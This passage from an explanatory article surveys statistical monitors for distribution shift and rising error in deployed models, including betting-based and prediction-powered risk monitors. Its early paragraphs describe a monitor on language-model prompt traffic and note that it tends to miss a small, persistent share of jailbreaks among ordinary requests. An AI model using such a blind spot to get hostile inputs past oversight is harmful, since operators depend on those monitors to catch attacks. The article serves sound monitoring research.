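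When Leong made the traffic more varied by mixing harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The KS test had detected a real difference between the mixed prompts and the reference sample, which didn't represent normal traffic. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. For CUSUM, one run of the experiment gave a rate near 100% and another gave 6.6%. Leong couldn't reconcile the two results and makes no claim about how CUSUM performs on mixed traffic.

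Leong also tried a conformal betting method that needs no separate threshold for each classifier. It raised false alarms in at most 1% of undisturbed streams, but Leong presents this rate as a measurement, "not as a proven anytime bound". Two obstacles to a proof are that the p-values all depend on the same 500 reference scores, and that the method keeps starting new bets but corrects for multiple testing only across the 50 active at any moment. Leong also drew the undisturbed streams at random from those 500 scores, so the test included no harmless prompts that were new to the monitor.

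Other recent monitors for language models also rely on measured or approximate limits on false alarms. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system that monitors a language model's decisions with CUSUM, a KS test and a test on predicted labels in windows of 50. Its designers simulate streams without a shift and set each alarm threshold so that at most 5% of these streams trigger an alarm. The reliability of this limit depends on how well the simulation matches real streams.

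*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the average run length of its monitors, but the bound holds only as the size of the reference sample goes to infinity. In the paper's experiments, 30 reference examples were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target, within the margin of error.

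### Simulated shifts and real ones

Even a benchmark's original training and test sets may differ in distribution. Developers normally treat MNIST's two sets as random parts of one collection, but tests by Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between them. The domain classifier's most confident predictions included many sixes, so the researchers compared the sixes in the two sets. Those in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

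Rabanser and colleagues chose the sixes after seeing the results, but correcting for all ten digits would still leave strong evidence of a difference. It probably arose because MNIST's creators put different writers in the training and test sets. Each writer contributed many digits, so the images aren't independent and the p-value is probably too small. Even so, the split is not IID, although Rabanser and colleagues judged the difference harmless to a digit classifier.

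Simulated shifts can contain accidental cues that make them easier to detect. Leong used a language model to paraphrase harmful prompts, but a manual check found that about 14% to 20% of the outputs were refusals. Removing the refusals that Leong could identify changed the detection delays only a little. In another condition, Leong hid harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 examples contained no harmful passage. The monitor detected these streams quickly, but it was mostly detecting the harmless text.

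A test stream can be unrealistic even when its examples are real. In a smaller experiment with jailbreaks from public databases, Leong's monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, but every prompt after the change was a jailbreak. A real service might receive a few jailbreaks among thousands of ordinary requests, which is much closer to the persistent small change that the KS monitor tends to miss.

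Zhou and colleagues compare simulated shifts with a real one. Their monitors learn from the data stream how recent data differ from older data, then bet that the difference will continue. One version uses differences in embeddings, and another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The researchers simulated shifts by raising the share of reviews that mention atmosphere from 52% to 88%, and by changing how many bird photographs showed a yellow bill or a white crown. The question-based monitor was the fastest to detect the shift in the reviews. On the photographs, it came second to a combination of the two versions.

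The real shift came from a system at the University of California, San Francisco, that drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. Zhou and colleagues compared rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the system. The embedding monitor and the combination detected this shift faster than the monitor based on questions. The update had changed the structure and length of the notes throughout, so no single question captured it as well as the question about atmosphere had captured the change in the reviews. A benchmark made only of narrow, simulated shifts would therefore have favoured the monitor that was slower at this hospital. The staff who ran the system still found the questions more useful, because the questions showed what had changed, such as doctors making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content.

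In all three settings, these adaptive monitors detected the shift faster than fixed monitors, which test for a change chosen in advance. On the restaurant reviews, even a fixed monitor that used a written description of the true shift was slow. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard to write a text whose embedding points in the right direction.

Results on medical images are another reason not to rely on one ranking. Rabanser and colleagues detected simulated image shifts best using a classifier's outputs, but Roschewitz and colleagues detected scanner shifts in mammography much better using image features. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), tested three detectors on the change in chest X-rays when COVID-19 appeared and on synthetic changes. Detection depended heavily on the sample size and the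 patients' characteristics. A hospital can therefore learn more from testing detectors on its own archived images, such as X-rays from before and after a past scanner change, than from a published average.

Some newer evaluations use shifts that arose naturally. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* compares a new monitor with seven existing detectors on data that include tissue slides stained at different hospitals, hospital records split by date, and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs that differs subtly from CIFAR-10. It counts an alarm as false if the shift doesn't make the model worse. Rabanser and colleagues counted the same alarm as a success, so the same behavior could earn a detector a good score in one study and a bad score in the other.

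## Does a detected shift mean that the model has got worse?

A detected shift does not mean that the model has got worse, because a real shift can leave its accuracy intact. The model can also fail when its inputs show no change. A shift is harmful only if it raises the model's error by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. To find out whether it has, the hospital needs some new labels or an assumption that takes their place.

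### Shifts that do no damage

COIL-100 is a collection of photographs of 100 objects, each seen from many angles. Rabanser and colleagues used the views from 0° to 175° as the reference sample and those from 180° to 355° as the new data. Their tests clearly detected the shift, and found none when both samples contained a random mix of angles. But the classifier was no less accurate on the new views, so there was no need to retrain it.

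The same kind of shift can be harmless for one model and harmful for another. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulates label shift between two classes that form round clouds of points, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the centres are 4 apart and 70% of points belong to class 1, the best classifier is wrong 2.1% of the time. If class 1's share falls to 30%, the same classifier's error rises only to 3.0%.

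Now suppose the centres are 2 apart and class 1 starts at 25%. The best classifier for this mix has an error of 12.7%, which rises to 26% if the share of class 1 rises to 75%. If the share falls to 10% instead, the error drops to 8.7%, so the shift improves the model's accuracy.

### Damage that leaves no trace in the inputs

Suppose the pneumonia classifier f has an error rate of e, and overnight every diagnosis Y (1 or 0) becomes 1 − Y while the X-rays stay the same. Then

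P(f(X) ≠ 1 − Y) = P(f(X) = Y) = 1 − e

P(alarm after the flip) = P(alarm before the flip)

By the first line, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. The second line holds for every test that uses only the images or the classifier's outputs, because neither has changed. The power of such a test therefore equals its false alarm rate, no matter how many X-rays the hospital collects.

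Real changes are rarely this extreme, but the argument also applies to milder ones. If a new diagnostic rule reverses the diagnosis for one X-ray in ten, the model's error rate can rise by up to ten percentage points even if the images stay the same.

### Does a bigger shift mean a bigger error?

The size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to how much worse the model gets. Atwell, Sicilia and colleagues (2022), in *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing*, studied programs that label how two pieces of text relate, for example whether one contrasts with the other. In more than 2,400 experiments, they trained these programs on one dataset and tested them on another, using texts that included news, biomedical papers, TED talks and Reddit posts. They then compared the change in error with several measures of the distance between the datasets, including MMD. The h-discrepancy, a measure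 that takes the classifier into account, tracked the change in error better than any of these.

To compute the h-discrepancy for the pneumonia classifier, the hospital would look for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the old X-rays but disagrees as often as possible on the new ones. If the best such classifier disagrees on 2% of the old images and 40% of the new ones, the h-discrepancy is 38 percentage points. The old data are then a poor guide to classifying the new images, because two classifiers that fit the old data almost equally well often disagree on the new images. If no second classifier produces a gap of more than 3 points, the pneumonia classifier will often transfer well.

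This reasoning only works if some single classifier could do well on both datasets, which is a common assumption in the theory of transferring models between datasets. The assumption fails when the diagnoses are flipped. The images are the same, so the h-discrepancy is close to 0, but the classifier is almost always wrong.

### Monitoring the error directly

If the hospital can obtain correct diagnoses for new patients, it can skip the question of whether the distribution has changed and test whether the error has risen too far. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that does this in three steps:

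1. From labelled reference patients, it computes an upper bound U on the old error rate.
2. After each new diagnosis, it computes a lower bound L on the running error, which is the expected error averaged over all patients since deployment.
3. It raises an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

Suppose the classifier was wrong on 10% of 1,000 reference patients, and the hospital tolerates a rise of 5 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any error measure between 0 and 1, gives a bound that holds with probability 97.5%:

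U = 0.10 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.143

The monitor therefore raises an alarm when L passes 19.3%. Tighter bounds exist for errors that vary little. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with 1,000 reference points, such a bound added about 2.5 percentage points instead of 4.3.

The lower bound L has to hold at all times simultaneously, and betting is one way to get it. For each possible error rate m, a gambler bets that the true rate is higher than m, and L is the lowest m whose gambler hasn't yet reached 40 times their starting capital. The probability that L ever exceeds the true rate is then at most 1/40, or 2.5%. There is also a 2.5% risk that U is too low, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

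The alarm comes sooner when the shift is more harmful. A gambler with the best fixed bet against an error rate of 19.3% needs about 110 patients to raise the alarm if the true rate is 30% from the first day, and about 1,600 if it is 22%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method for harmful shifts, whose expected delay is also shorter when the error rises more.

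Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their monitor on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They applied motion blur to the digits, added zigzag lines, or moved the digits to one side. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently did more damage than their tolerance allowed.

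The monitor doesn't need a diagnosis for every patient, but the patients who are diagnosed must be representative. If the hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients the classifier flags, the cases it misses will never count as errors. Late diagnoses are less of a problem, since they delay the alarm but don't cause false alarms.

### The current error

Like DDM, a monitor of the running error reacts slowly after a long period of low error. Suppose the error is 10% for 5,000 patients and then jumps to 30%. The running error passes 15%, the most the hospital tolerates, only after about 1,670 more patients. Passing 19.3% takes about 4,350 patients after the jump, even before allowing for sampling error in L.

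Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the expected error has stayed within a fixed limit ε at every step. They make no assumption about how the distribution changes, and successive observations may depend on one another. Their gambler's capital is multiplied at each step by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 15% and λ = 2, a wrong diagnosis multiplies the capital by 2.7 and a correct one multiplies it by 0.7. If the chance of an error is exactly 15%, the average is 0.15 × 2.7 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 1, so the game is fair. An alarm at a capital of 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever being false.

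The gambler chooses λ from past errors and doesn't bet while their average is below ε. If that average covered the full history, the gambler in the example would not bet on about 1,670 patients after the jump, so Timans and colleagues use only recent observations. A shorter window makes the monitor respond faster, but also makes it more likely to raise a false alarm after a misleading run of errors.

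They also monitor many versions of a model in parallel. A hospital could monitor one version of its classifier for each probability threshold at which it might flag a patient. If flagging at 50% starts to cause too many errors, flagging at 30% may still be acceptable. Once every version has failed, the model needs an update. The limit on false alarms applies to each version separately, so it doesn't cover a hospital that keeps switching to whichever version currently looks best.

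One of their tests used satellite images of buildings and land use. They trained a classifier on the first 11 years and monitored it on the next five, with an error limit of 10%. The classifier predicted a set of possible land uses, and a prediction counted as an error if the set left out the right one. The error rate fell slightly in the second of the five years and then rose steeply. Comparing the running average of the errors with the limit rejected some versions too early. Among the methods that kept false alarms under control, the betting method had the shortest delays. A second test, on a ship's gas turbine whose compressor slowly wore out, gave similar results.

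Both monitors need correct labels after the predictions, and in a hospital each label may cost a radiologist's time.

### Labelling only the most unusual images

Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a domain classifier to choose which images to label. Once the classifier has detected a shift, a radiologist diagnoses the X-rays it ranks as most typical of the new data. If the pneumonia classifier does badly on these X-rays, the shift may be harmful. In their experiments, a good estimate of accuracy on the new data required labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth as many images as there were in total. For 10,000 X-rays, that would be 10 to 100 labels.

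However, the top-ranked images are not a random sample. Suppose 5% of the new X-rays have an artefact that always misleads the pneumonia classifier. If the radiologist diagnoses only those images, accuracy will appear to be zero, although overall accuracy has fallen by at most 5 percentage points. The method also doesn't work if only the diagnoses have changed, because the domain classifier then has no difference to detect.

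### Prediction-powered monitoring

Another option is to let a second model supply most of the labels and use a few real labels to correct its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) build a monitor on this idea in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 new X-rays without diagnoses and 200 with them. A second model reads all of them, and the hospital counts a proxy error whenever the pneumonia classifier disagrees with the second model. On the 10,000 unlabelled X-rays, the proxy error rate is 12%. On the 200 labelled ones, the hospital can compare proxy errors with real ones:

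| | Proxy error | No proxy error |
|---|---|---|
| **Real error** | 20 | 10 |
| **No real error** | 4 | 166 |

There are 30 real errors and 24 proxy errors, so the proxy is too low by 6/200, or 3 points. The corrected estimate is

0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15

The standard error of the first term is 0.3 points, because it comes from 10,000 images. The standard error of the correction is 1.9 points, so the 200 labelled cases account for about 97% of the estimate's variance. Even a million unlabelled X-rays would hardly make the estimate more precise.

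The 200 labels alone would also have given an estimate of 15%, but with a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding the proxy therefore improves precision by as much as about 160 extra diagnoses would. It helps because the proxy errors overlap with the real ones. If the 24 proxy errors had been unrelated to the real ones, only about 4 would have coincided. The correction would then have had a standard error of 3.4 points, and the hospital would have done better to ignore the second model.

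Zhang and colleagues guard against this by multiplying the proxy by a weight η, both in the average over unlabelled cases and in the correction. A weight of 0 ignores the second model. The best weight is

η = Cov(real error, proxy error) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(proxy error))

for n labelled and N unlabelled cases. In the example it is 0.76, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 1.8 points. A monitor has to choose each weight from earlier data only, so that the estimate stays unbiased.

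The monitor then computes bounds and raises alarms as Podkopaev and Ramdas's does. Its limit on false alarms holds whatever the quality of the second model, and a bad second model only delays the alarm. The limit requires the labelled and unlabelled patients at each step to come from the same distribution, so the hospital should choose at random whom to label. The monitor can detect flipped diagnoses because they change the correction.

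In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, using unlabelled cases alongside labelled ones led to modestly earlier alarms. Their prediction-powered monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. When they gradually added noise to photographs, the true running error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. A monitor that used no labels didn't raise an alarm during the experiment.

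They also monitored a small language model answering questions that became harder at step 200. Its running error passed the tolerated level at step 280, but the labels-only monitor didn't raise an alarm until about step 530. With proxy labels from other language models, the average alarm came between steps 450 and 509, depending on the labeller, and was earliest with GPT-4.1, the most capable one. These experiments allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, so a hospital that allowed a lower probability would have to wait longer for an alarm.

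### Estimating harm without labels

Labels sometimes arrive too late to be useful. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input. These predictions are often inaccurate, so the method uses them only to separate cases with a high predicted error from the rest. It uses labelled reference data to choose the cut-off that catches the most real errors while keeping false discoveries to at most 20% of the flagged cases.

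For example, suppose the pneumonia classifier is wrong on 10% of reference patients and the second model flags 8%. Of all reference patients, 6.4% are flagged and misclassified, and 1.6% are flagged but classified correctly. Later the second model flags 20% of new patients. If false discoveries still make up at most 1.6% of patients, at least 18.4% of the new patients are misclassified, well above 10%. The monitor also subtracts a margin for sampling error, which this example omits.

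The guarantee on false alarms depends on that condition. If a new scanner produces unfamiliar images that the second model flags but the classifier handles well, false discoveries increase and the hospital may get a false alarm. In simulated shifts on tabular data, false discoveries almost always stayed below 25% of flagged cases, but sometimes reached 40%. A hospital without labels can't check whether its data are one of the exceptions. It also can't detect flipped diagnoses this way, because the second model receives only the images.

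Amoukou and colleagues' main experiments use a more sensitive version, which compares the 18.4% with the 6.4% of reference patients who were both flagged and misclassified. This version can raise an alarm even when the total number of errors hasn't changed, if the second model flags more of them than before.

They tested it on US census data by training a model in each state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applying the model to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 1% of them. The test counted even the smallest rise in error as harmful, which probably made some of the shifts very hard to detect. Even so, the lack of an alarm was weak evidence that a model still worked.

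### Changed patients or broken data?

Even if the hospital knows that a model has got worse, it needs to know why before it can fix it. If the patients have changed, the model may need retraining, but if a software fault has corrupted their records, the hospital should have the software repaired. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, shows that either cause can produce the same shift in the recorded data.

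Its main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users with their listening records and enters zeros. This error doesn't affect how many leave.

The distinction matters for estimating the model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting, which gives old cases more weight if they resemble the new ones, treats every zero as a truly inactive user. Optimal transport pairs old and new records and carries the old labels over, as if only the recording had changed. The study compared their estimates of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with the true score. These are the average errors:

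| What changed | Assuming the score is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes and does worse than no adjustment for the other.

The study solves this by reproducing both changes on old, labelled data. If a fault has deleted the ages of 60% of new patients, the hospital deletes 60% of the ages in its old records and fills the gaps in the same way. It then reweights the old patients to match the new ones on features that the fault didn't affect, runs the model and scores it against the old diagnoses. To estimate the benefit of a repair, it repeats the test without deleting the ages. On the streaming data with missing values, estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 points with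 this method, 4.9 with importance weighting and 13.5 with no adjustment.

The researchers simulated the faults and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified all of them. In a separate 12-week illustration, a failed match affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. In week 12, updating some old listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

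The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before. The study doesn't establish the cause. Users similar to earlier ones may have become more likely to leave. Reweighting old cases can't reproduce that change, because each case keeps its old label.
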